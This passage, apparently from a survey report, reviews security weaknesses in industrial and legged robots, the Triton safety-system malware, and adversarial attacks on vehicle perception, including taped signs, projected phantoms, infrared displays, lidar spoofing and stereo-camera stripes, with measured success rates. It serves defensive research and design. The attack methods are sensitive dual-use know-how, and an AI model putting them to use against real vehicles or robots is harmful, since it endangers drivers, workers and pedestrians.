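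For the second, they changed the text on the handheld unit. The display showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off, when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. An operator who trusted the display might walk up to a robot that an attacker could set moving at any moment.

The third attack, unlike the first two, was not demonstrated. It was meant to drive the motors beyond their physical limits. The researchers prepared the false calibration data but never started the robot with it, because they couldn't risk destroying the machine. A technician who normally operated the robot looked at the data and confirmed that the attack would have worked.

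The robot's emergency stop and the switch that an operator must hold down during manual control were much harder to subvert, because they were wired to a safety board made mostly of relays and simple circuits, which users can't reprogram. Quarta and colleagues note that an operator with an electromechanical stop can halt a robot as soon as it behaves oddly. But an operator misled by the false display has no reason to press the button until the arm moves, which may be too late.

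Newer designs had less of this protection. Some ABB controllers used software alone to switch between manual and automatic mode, including the controller of the YuMi, a robot built to work beside people without a cage. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its software that an attacker could change the mode without the operator. Some other makers had built the emergency stop in software or put it on a wireless handheld unit, so an attacker might block the signal or send a false one.

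ABB confirmed the flaws and fixed or mitigated them all before publication. It considered the weak protection of stored passwords intentional, reasoning that user accounts were mainly there to prevent mistakes. That view was common at the time. Robot safety standards didn't consider deliberate attackers, and more than half of the 20 robotics experts who answered the researchers' survey didn't think a cyberattack on a robot was realistic. The survey was too small to represent the industry. The researchers also found 28 robots reachable from the open internet.

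### Safety limits stored as data

In August 2017, IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* examined robot arms that depend even more on software. Universal Robots sells these arms for work beside people, without a cage. Workers are protected by limits on the arm's speed, force and momentum, and by virtual planes that it must not cross. The company that installs the robot sets these limits and locks them with a password.

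IOActive, a security firm, combined six flaws to change the limits over the network, switch off the safety planes and the emergency buttons and sensors, and move the arm at will. It ran its published example on the maker's simulator with the robot's real control software. IOActive cites a Canadian study which found that one of the smaller arms could fracture a skull even at low speed.

Installers often write the checksum of the safety settings on the robot, much as OSHA suggests, so that others can check later whether the settings have changed. IOActive produced altered settings with the same checksum, so inspectors would have had trouble noticing the change. A simple checksum catches accidental changes, but a controller needs a cryptographic signature to detect deliberate ones, because an attacker can't produce the signature without a secret key. Quarta and colleagues had recommended signatures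 for the same reason.

IOActive had told Universal Robots about the flaws in January, but they were still unfixed at publication seven months later. According to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, the company's general manager said it was aware of the findings, but its May update hadn't addressed them. Another maker, Rethink Robotics, appeared to have fixed its flaws by February. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that IOActive had found nearly 50 flaws in products from six makers, including these two.

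### Triton: malware in a plant's safety system

In the same year, attackers reached a safety system at a working industrial site. The attack involved no AI or robots, but it is relevant because the system had the same job as a robot's protective stop, and engineers had deliberately kept it separate from the equipment it supervised.

Large chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of dedicated controllers that shut the process down when they detect dangerous conditions. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers entered the computer networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, reached its safety system, and installed malware there in June 2017 and again in August. SecurityWeek identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh in Saudi Arabia. The malware, Triton, gave the attackers complete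 remote control of the plant's Schneider Electric safety controllers.

The plant escaped damage because Triton had bugs. Several controllers detected a fault the malware had caused and put the plant into a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the intruders. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment of an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute. US prosecutors allege that Triton was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, and that it accidentally set off two emergency shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations. Robert Lee, head of the industrial security firm Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people".

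The safety system was separate hardware, but attackers could still install the malware on it under two conditions. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, explains that they needed access to the safety network and a physical key switch in the position that allows new programs. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that some of the plant's controllers had been left in that position, and that the attackers found one connected to sulfur recovery and burner equipment.

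In the Triton attack, the safety controllers detected internal faults and shut down even with hostile code running on them. But this happened because the attackers made mistakes, and a better version of the code might have left the plant unprotected, with no sign of trouble. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, found the same group inside a second facility. Schneider Electric released a corrected controller version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that plants were still using older ones.

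### Humanoid and four-legged robots

By 2025 researchers could buy their own walking robots, and many chose models from the Chinese company Unitree. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a critical flaw in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Unitree's G1 humanoid. Two other humanoids and two four-legged models had the same flaw. The G1 also sent sensor data and data about its condition to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) lists ten weaknesses in the phone app, wireless link and internal software of the Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot.

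*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment, rating the G1 a B+ because its testers couldn't break one of the robot's two layers of encryption in more than 500 attempts. But good encryption of stored files doesn't help much if an attacker can get in through the wireless setup.

Several of the flaws found later gave an attacker full control. Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes two such flaws in the Go2, which he found with a colleague. In August he published two more, in the G1 EDU humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that both led to full control of the computer that runs the robot's walking, and that one attack could begin over Bluetooth. That attack relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which gave out a robot's secret keys without checking that the person asking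 owned the robot. Laflamme also showed the attack spreading from one G1 to another, but only between two robots in one room.

Unitree responded faster than Universal Robots had. It fixed the cloud service in July, before Laflamme published. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that new robot software released on September 1 is said to block the attack, although Laflamme hasn't checked it. He praised the company's security team, which paid him $6,700 in rewards. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, with no known attacks.

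Unitree is prominent partly because researchers can afford its robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, finds stark differences between makers and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a common benchmark for good security. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, is at the other end of the security range. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Spain's cybersecurity agency warned that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or send it an emergency stop without logging in. A second flaw would let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator. The agency knew of no fix.

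The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of robot security flaws on December 2, 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it holds 255 published flaws specific to robots. An attacker could use 167 of them over a network with no login and no action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group estimated that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this doesn't mean that anyone has carried out such attacks.

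### When an independent safety function protects people

A safety function that works independently of the rest of the machine can protect people even when a trained model misreads a scene, someone misleads the model through language, or an intruder controls the main computer. The cases above show that only some designs provide this protection.

The stop has to reach the motors without passing through software that an attacker could control. In a hard-wired circuit, relays let power through to the motors only while every button, gate switch and light curtain keeps the circuit closed. Pressing the button opens the circuit and cuts power to the motors. The stop doesn't depend on a computer receiving a message, so an intruder has nothing to block or rewrite. ABB's safety board comes close to this design, but a wireless stop button and a software switch between operating modes do not.

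The circuit should also have its own power supply and cut the motors if that supply fails. Otherwise, a fault that disables the robot's computer could disable the stop as well.

A safety system's limits must be out of reach of the network. Universal Robots arms enforce whatever limits they have stored, so an attacker could replace the safe values an installer had set with dangerous ones. Separate hardware didn't solve this problem at the plant that Triton hit, because engineers could reprogram the safety controllers from a connected computer. A key switch can solve it if people turn it back after every change. The FBI therefore recommends an alarm for whenever the key is in the programming position, along with an isolated safety network and locked cabinets.

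Makers moved the limits into software despite these risks because an arm that works beside people needs different limits for each task and tool, and somebody has to be able to set them. A cage with a gate switch is simple and hard to attack, but it keeps people away from the robot. About 30% of respondents to the survey by Quarta and colleagues found the standard safety measures too restrictive for some uses, and 60% had customized them. Requiring a person at the robot to approve each change would preserve most of this flexibility and still defeat a purely remote attack.

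Even a perfectly isolated safety function protects only against the dangers it measures. A force limit doesn't detect what the gripper is holding, and a light curtain protects people who cross it but not those who later use a badly welded part. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that control-level limits were often enough for conventional machines but may not be for robots directed by AI, because these robots keep changing their goals and plans, and a series of individually safe actions can add up to a dangerous result. For example, a robot might stay below every speed and force limit while stacking boxes in front of a fire exit. Their argument comes from a survey of the field, not an experiment. It doesn't weaken the case for hard-wired limits against crushing and collision, but it does mean that those limits can't guarantee safety whatever the AI does.

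### Machines that cannot safely lose power

A safety stop also depends on the machine being safe once it has stopped. This is usually true of a factory arm, because brakes hold its joints when the power goes off. The Raven II has such brakes on the main joints of each arm, but stopping during surgery could still harm the patient.

Legged robots are a harder case. A humanoid stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall. Suppose a 35 kg humanoid collapses and its center of mass drops by 0.6 m. The fall releases

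$$E = mgh = 35 \times 9.81 \times 0.6 \approx 206\ \text{J}$$

The same robot moving at 250 mm per second, the speed limit for programming industrial robots, has a kinetic energy of only about 1 J. The fall could be worse if the robot is on stairs or carrying a load. A four-legged robot can stand without constantly balancing and is usually lower, but its motors still hold up its body, so it too will sink or drop when they lose power unless its joints lock.

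If a robot's emergency stop command cuts power to its motors, anyone who can send that command over Wi-Fi can make the robot collapse, perhaps onto a person.

The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down before switching off. But crouching requires working balance software, which normally runs on the same computer that controls walking, and Laflamme took over that computer in the G1 EDU. An intruder there could prevent the robot from sitting down, while a hard-wired power cut would still work and make the robot fall.

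Designers can reduce the problem but not remove it. A separate, locked-down processor could handle the crouch, with a hard-wired power cut if the robot doesn't obey within a second or two. Joints that lock or give way slowly would soften the collapse. On level ground, the simplest protection is to keep people at a distance, because a robot that topples where it stands can't hit anyone farther away than its own height, measured with its arms outstretched and including whatever it is carrying.

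## From 2019: tests on production cars, and attacks that use light instead of stickers

By the end of 2018 researchers had fooled several classifiers and detectors, but only models they had trained or downloaded themselves. Outsiders don't know how a production car's model works, what images the maker trained it on or what other software checks its output, and they can usually see only the result on the dashboard. Researchers could not settle the dispute over whether stickers threatened real cars without testing a production car.

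The first tests on production cars used speed limit signs, because most cars of the time could not read other signs. Even cars that could recognize a stop sign did not brake for it. Some cars passed speed limits to the cruise control, so a misread limit could change the car's speed.

### A drive around a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, described what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They designed altered speed limit signs to fool two classifiers of their own and relied on the attack transferring to the car's system. They kept the changes to shades of gray so that the signs would look worn or sun-damaged.

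They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on the car. Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 m away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. A different classifier, which they hadn't used to design the signs, then read the photographs. Each sign's score was

$$\text{score}=\frac{\#\{i:\ f(t_i(\tilde{x}))\neq y\ \text{ and }\ f(t_i(x))=y\}}{\#\{i:\ f(t_i(x))=y\}}$$

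Here $x$ is the ordinary sign, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one, and $t_i$ is the view from camera position $i$. $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and $\#$ counts the positions that meet the condition. The score leaves out positions from which the classifier misread the ordinary sign, so those errors don't inflate it. About 100 signs scored above 0.9, and the researchers chose by eye which of these to print.

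The researchers placed the printed signs among ordinary ones on a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h in a car whose make they did not name. They drove several laps over several hours, in changing light, and recorded the sign-recognition system's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the system, and those that did worked on almost every lap.

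The 40% applies only to signs that had survived the screening, not to altered signs in general. It shows that a patient attacker can find signs that work. Morgulis and colleagues also counted it as a success when the system froze for about a minute, which happened with some signs, and as a failure when the system didn't react to a sign at all. For a stop sign, counting no reaction as a failure would be wrong, because a hiding attack aims to keep the car from reacting. The test measured what the system read, not whether the car would have changed its speed.

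### Tape on a speed limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, tested two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras used a chip and software from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. McAfee's researchers had first used stickers to make a webcam classifier read a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. They switched to speed limit signs when they found that cars didn't act on stop signs.

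Stickers designed for the webcam classifier worked on the Tesla almost immediately. The researchers then used fewer and fewer of them, until a single two-inch piece of black tape made the car read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that they ran 125 tests of various sticker designs on the Model X over four days. They tested the single piece of tape 43 times, and the camera read 85 in 25 of those tests, or 58%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 72%.

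The car sped up only after the driver switched on the cruise control by double-tapping a lever, and it then took 85 mph as its target every time. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, its driver braked well before the car reached 85. The Register reports that the car was going about 50 mph when the driver braked. Braking distance at 50 mph is twice what it is at 35, and at 85 it is almost six times as long.

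Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye did not consider the test an attack. According to MIT Technology Review, a Mobileye spokesperson suggested that a person would also read the altered sign as 85, and said that autonomous vehicles would check their cameras against other data, such as maps compiled from many cars. The company also argued that it had designed the system to assist a human driver, not for autonomous driving (Claims Journal, 2020).

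Mobileye had a point about human drivers, because the tape changed the shape of a digit and made the sign look more like an 85, whereas the patterns on the 2018 stop signs left the lettering intact. But McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't realize it had been altered, which suggests that they still read 35. Neither company cited a test with drivers. Even a driver who misread the number would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on a street that looked like a 35 mph one, while the Tesla accepted it. A map would have let the car detect the mismatch too.

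The attack failed on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited. Mobileye said its newer versions handled such cases. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras by then, and its newest cars didn't seem to read signs at all. But the older camera remained in use, and owners of the affected Teslas could not upgrade it. Fortune (2020) reports that Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, called a real attack "quite improbable" before cars became truly autonomous.

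### Hiding a sign from a newer car

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, designed their patterns on YOLOv5, a later member of the detector family that researchers had attacked in 2018. A distant sign looks small and blurred to a car's camera, so they optimized each pattern over simulated views that included blur and low resolution. On a new 2021-model vehicle, which they did not name, they then tested a hiding attack and an attack meant to make the system misread the sign as anything else. Both fooled the vehicle's sign recognition.

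This was better evidence about hiding attacks than the 2019 track test provided, but it still came from one vehicle. Researchers studied the question again in 2025 with four production cars.

### Stickers along the edge

The patterns in these tests stayed on the sign, where anyone could notice and report them. A sticker is most conspicuous over the lettering, where drivers look. *The Outline of Deception* therefore confines the pattern to a thin ring along the sign's border, covering less than 10% of the image on average. The pattern's colors and texture also have to match the rest of the sign.

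The researchers tested the ring only on classifiers. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m away at angles of up to 15 degrees, and cropped each photograph to the sign. The classifier they had designed the patterns for misread 78.3% of the photographs. Three other classifiers misread between 43% and 52%. All four read the unaltered prints correctly.

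The test distances were short, even allowing for the small prints. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so at 1.5 m it takes up as much of the picture's width as a 75 cm stop sign at about 5 m. A car at 30 mph has to register the sign at three times that distance, and the success rate was already falling as the camera moved back. The researchers used formulas that compare the altered image with the original to measure how well the ring was hidden, but didn't ask people whether they noticed it.

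### Phantom signs

Attacks that use light leave no trace on the sign. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used projectors and screens to display "phantoms", flat images that a car treats as real objects. An attacker can make one without knowing anything about the car's model, because a phantom is just a picture of a person or a road sign. The model correctly identifies what the picture shows, and its only error is treating the picture as a real object.

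In one test, the researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road at night and drove a Tesla Model X toward it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car automatically braked to 14 mph. To find out how briefly a phantom could appear and still fool the car, they also placed a screen 2 m in front of the Tesla and played 24 videos in which a stop sign appeared for between one frame (about 1/24 of a second) and one second. WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the Tesla reliably. An eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers but doesn't control the car.

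Finally, they hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a television beside a campus road to simulate a hacked digital billboard. A Model X with Tesla's newer hardware, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The researchers give the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds on their project page and 500 milliseconds elsewhere. The longer figure fits better with the 0.42 seconds that the Tesla needed.

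These appearing attacks made the car brake or stop, but a false speed limit can have the opposite effect. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes a test by Nassi's team in which a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye 630 drove down a narrow street while a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building. The limit that the device showed the driver rose from 30 to 90 km/h. A car that set its own speed from that reading would have sped up.

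Tesla replied to the researchers that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, a member of the team, answered that people don't use it that way. Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, said the attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars because they use lidar, which measures distance and isn't affected by pictures. The team had not tested any car with lidar.

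Miller's objection is convincing for the projected pedestrian, since lidar would find only flat road there. It is less convincing for signs, because lidar can't read them. A car could ignore any sign where its lidar doesn't detect a separate panel of the right size, but it would then also ignore real signs that the lidar missed. Nassi made the same point about obstacles. The Tesla braked for the projected figure based on its camera alone, although it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected the figure. Nassi called this a "better safe than sorry" approach and warned that a car that waited for its other sensors to confirm an obstacle would probably have some accidents.

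### Projecting a pattern onto a real sign

A projector can also hide a real stop sign, by shining an adversarial pattern onto it. The camera then records the light that the sign reflects from both the surroundings and the projector:

$$I = \rho\,(E_a + E_p)$$

$I$ is the brightness at one point of the sign, and $\rho$ is the fraction of light that the sign reflects there. $E_a$ is the light falling on that point from the sun, sky and street lamps, and $E_p$ is the light from the projector. A projector can only add light, so it can't darken part of a sign as a sticker can. How much difference the added light makes depends on the ratio of $E_p$ to $E_a$.

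A 2,000-lumen projector covering a 75 cm stop sign would add about 4,300 lux. Direct sunlight is around 100,000 lux, so at noon the pattern would change the sign's brightness by about 4%. At dusk, with 10 lux from the sky, the projected light on the sign would be more than 400 times as bright as the skylight.

*SLAP*, the 2020 study that pointed out the drawbacks of fixed patches, tested such projections on detectors and classifiers. In dim light, the projections caused errors in up to 99% of cases. The attacker can switch the projector on for one car and off for the next, but people can also see the pattern while it is on.

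### Flicker that only a camera records

Many cameras do not record a whole picture at once. Their sensors have a rolling shutter, which records the picture row by row from top to bottom. If the light changes during that time, some rows come out bright and others dark, and the picture shows horizontal stripes. The number of rows in one full cycle, a bright stripe and a dark one together, is

$$N = \frac{1}{f\,t_{\text{row}}}$$

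where $f$ is the number of flickers per second and $t_{\text{row}}$ is the delay between one row and the next. With a delay of 30 microseconds and a lamp that flickers 1,000 times a second, a cycle takes up about 33 rows. People see a steady light, because the eye blends flicker that fast. If the lamp switches between colors, the stripes are colored.

Stripes alone would not be much use to an attacker. A stop sign 20 m away might be 38 rows tall in a typical picture, with room for about one cycle, and the stripes would move up or down the sign from one frame to the next. A classifier might make a different mistake in each frame, and a tracker would discard most of these mistakes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, built GhostStripe, which times the flicker to the camera's operation and the car's movement so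 that the stripes stay in roughly the same place on the sign.

In tests with a camera on a moving vehicle, GhostStripe made a sign-recognition model give the same wrong label in up to 94% of frames as the vehicle passed. The researchers did not test a production car's own system. The attack requires roadside equipment that tracks the approaching car, and strong daylight washes out the stripes, as it does projected patterns. A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once, would record no stripes.

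### Infrared light

People can't see light with wavelengths above about 760 nanometers, but the sensors in ordinary digital cameras respond to wavelengths of up to about 1,000 nanometers. Most camera makers fit a filter that blocks infrared light. Some vehicle cameras have no filter because the extra light improves their images in the dark. In those images, an infrared lamp appears red, purple or magenta.

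In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at traffic signs so that the reflection made a colored patch in the camera's picture. They tested two common designs of sign-recognition system with four infrared-sensitive cameras. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time in stationary indoor tests, and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors with the camera on a moving vehicle. Passers-by would see nothing unusual on the sign, but a laser strong enough for this attack can injure their eyes.

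In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) replaced the laser with low-power infrared lamps on a small spinning arm, like the fan-shaped advertising displays that seem to draw pictures in the air. The arm turns so fast that the camera records a complete disc or a set of wedges, while people see the sign through a faint blur. An attacker can turn the lamps on remotely for a particular car.

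The researchers first used a simulation to find the best place for the display on the sign. They then filmed a stop sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20 m away and ran the videos through ten classifiers and two detectors. The table gives the share of frames that each of five of these models got wrong when the display showed a full disc 30 cm across. The researchers had used only the first two models to choose the display's position.

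| Model | Type | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | Classifier | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base | Classifier | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13% |
| YOLO11 | Detector | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLO11 missed the sign in every frame at 15 and 20 m. It found the sign in every frame at 5 m, but that is too late for a car at 30 mph to stop. Only a pattern of two wedges fooled Faster R-CNN, and only at 20 m. With the lamps off and the arm still spinning, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small recognized the sign in every frame, so the arm itself did not cause their errors.

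Kühr and colleagues also drove a car carrying their camera toward a 30 km/h speed limit sign in an indoor parking lot, starting 30 m away and going no faster than 10 km/h. Across five runs, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames. The test did not include a stop sign or a detector, and the researchers chose not to test any car's own driving system.

Like a projector, the spinning display fails in daylight, but for a different reason. The camera must expose each frame for at least one full turn of the arm, or it records only part of the pattern. One turn takes 20 milliseconds at 50 turns a second, and cameras use far shorter exposures in bright light. The attack therefore works only indoors, at dusk or at night. In night tests with car headlights on the sign, the full disc made ResNet-50 misclassify it in every frame at all four distances.

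An infrared filter stopped the attack. In a comparison using the same type of sensor, two classifiers misread every image without the filter and none with it. A filter would probably stop the laser too, with some loss of night vision for the camera, but carmakers can't easily add one to vehicles already on the road. It also wouldn't stop the visible-light display that Kühr and colleagues built. The display's blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every frame at every distance tested, though people could see them.

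### Making an obstacle vanish from lidar

Cars also stop for things that have no sign, such as a pedestrian or a broken-down truck. Here lidar can correct the camera, which is why Miller trusted it against phantoms. But lidar has a weakness of its own. It sends out a laser pulse and calculates the distance to an object from the time $t$ until the echo returns:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo from 20 m away takes about 133 billionths of a second. The sensor can't easily tell its own echo from another laser's pulse that arrives at a plausible moment. Attackers first used this to create false objects.

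Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used a laser to hide real obstacles from lidar. The laser made the sensor record false points very close to itself instead of the obstacle's true echoes. Driving software routinely discards points that close, for example because they may belong to the car's own body, so no points remained where the obstacle stood. In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. The attack also deceived three lidar-based obstacle detectors, including those of Apollo and Autoware, but the researchers studied its effect on driving decisions in a simulator.

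Hitting a small sensor on a fast car with a laser is much harder than hitting one in a laboratory. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds an approaching lidar, tracks it and aims the laser automatically. It worked from as far as 110 m away. With the vehicle driving at 60 km/h, the attack hid an obstacle from the lidar in at least 96% of cases until the vehicle was 20 m from it. A car that relied on lidar alone would detect the obstacle only then, and to stop in time it would have to brake at about 7 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

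The attack also worked on recent lidars that vary their pulses to recognize their own echoes, but only if the attacker knew the timing of the sensor's scan. It requires custom-built tracking equipment near the road. It affects only the lidar, so a car whose camera still detects the obstacle can brake if its software acts on the camera alone, as the Tesla did for the phantom pedestrian.

### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

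Some cars and many robots and drones measure distance with two cameras side by side instead of lidar. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the nearer it is, the larger the shift:

$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{s}$$

$Z$ is the distance, $B$ is the gap between the cameras, $f$ is the lens's focal length in pixels, and $s$ is the shift in pixels. To find $s$, the software has to match each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one. On a surface with regular stripes, several points look alike, so the software may choose the wrong stripe.

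If two cameras are 0.3 m apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an obstacle 15 m away shifts by 20 pixels between their pictures. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a mismatch by one stripe changes the shift to 25 or 15 pixels, so the obstacle seems to be 12 or 20 m away. Overestimating the distance is the dangerous error because the car can brake too late. The stripes grow in the pictures as the car approaches, so if the same mismatch continues, the obstacle always seems a third farther away than it is. A car at 30 mph that needs 15 m to stop would start braking about 11 m from the obstacle and hit it at around 15 mph.

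University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes research that found this weakness in several sensors, conventional matching programs and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who also took part in the infrared laser study and the 2023 lidar study, led the work. According to the university, an attacker can use a small, well-placed pattern to make an obstacle seem much closer or much farther away. In its driving scenario, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system under test misjudged part of the vehicle as close enough to trigger braking. A needless stop is therefore the better-supported danger for cars, though Rampazzi warns that a drone or robot that misjudges distance could collide with something. A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

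## 2023 to 2025: measuring whether the vehicle fails to stop

By 2022 researchers had fooled detectors on real roads and the sign recognition in several production cars, but nobody had shown a car driving through a stop sign because of an altered pattern. Researchers measured success by counting frames, photographs or dashboard readings. Even if a detector misses a sign in most frames, the car may still stop, as long as the tracker registers the sign while the car still has room to brake.

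In 2023, Wang and colleagues examined whether the most effective published attacks would make a complete driving system cross the stop line. The same study measured how far away detectors find an ordinary stop sign.

### Published attacks in a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested three attacks against four detectors, in five attack-detector pairings. RP2 is the detector version of the sticker attack from 2017 and 2018. SIB comes from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2022 study that hid signs from a production car.

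The researchers printed each altered stop sign at full size and stood it at the roadside. In earlier studies the camera had moved straight toward the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do. The researchers filmed the sign from the lane, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and calculated how often the detector found it in each of nine stretches of road.

The driving took place in a simulator. The car started with perfect detections of the sign, and the program deleted some of them at random, at the rate measured on the real road. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of the frames between 15 and 20 m, the program deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs at each of three speeds typical of roads with stop signs: 25, 30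 and 35 mph.

None of the attacks caused a violation in any setting where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, even though RP2 hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average and the five pairings hid it in about 45%. In each case the tracker had registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance. Against SIB, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. Apollo's tracker drops a sign only after six missed frames, and at that detection rate the chance that any given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million.

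Ten runs are too few to rule out an attack that occasionally works. An attack that worked a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing in all ten. The random deletion also treats each frame as independent, whereas real misses tend to cluster because consecutive frames look alike. A tracker loses a sign more easily when misses cluster, so the simulation may have somewhat underestimated the risk that the car fails to stop.

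### What the 71.2% counted

The average for RP2 is high mainly because its target, YOLOv2, was bad at finding distant signs. The road measurements give these miss rates:

| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | RP2 sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four stretches) | 100% | 100% |

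Averaged over the nine stretches in the same way, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time. The attack added less than five percentage points to that, all of it within 10 m of the sign. Even at 25 mph a car needs about 10 m to stop, so the attack increased misses only where the car was already too close to stop in time. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

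*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) identifies another way tests can overestimate an attack's success. A detector often draws several boxes around one object, and many tests use lenient rules for how closely a box must match the object. The paper proposes a stricter count designed with pedestrian safety in mind. It also reports that patterns optimized on low-resolution pictures often fail on the sharper images in driving datasets.

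### Attacks aimed at the critical range

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the moment when the car has to decide. Their first change concerned the simulated views over which an attacker averages the loss. Earlier attacks had given every size of sign in the picture equal weight, but a moving camera doesn't see all sizes equally often. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the car drives at constant speed $v$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames $F$ recorded by the time the sign has grown to size $s$ satisfies

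$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v\,s^2}$$

The sign therefore appears at around 20 pixels in four times as many frames as at around 40. Most of the approach is small, distant views, so an attack that weights all sizes equally gives too much weight to the large ones.

The second change was to ignore views from distances that can't affect whether the vehicle stops. The critical range runs from the farthest point at which the detector finds an ordinary sign down to the braking distance. A nearby sign is large, sharp and hard to hide, so a pattern that doesn't have to work at close range can work better farther away.

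With both changes, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by about 70 points on average:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

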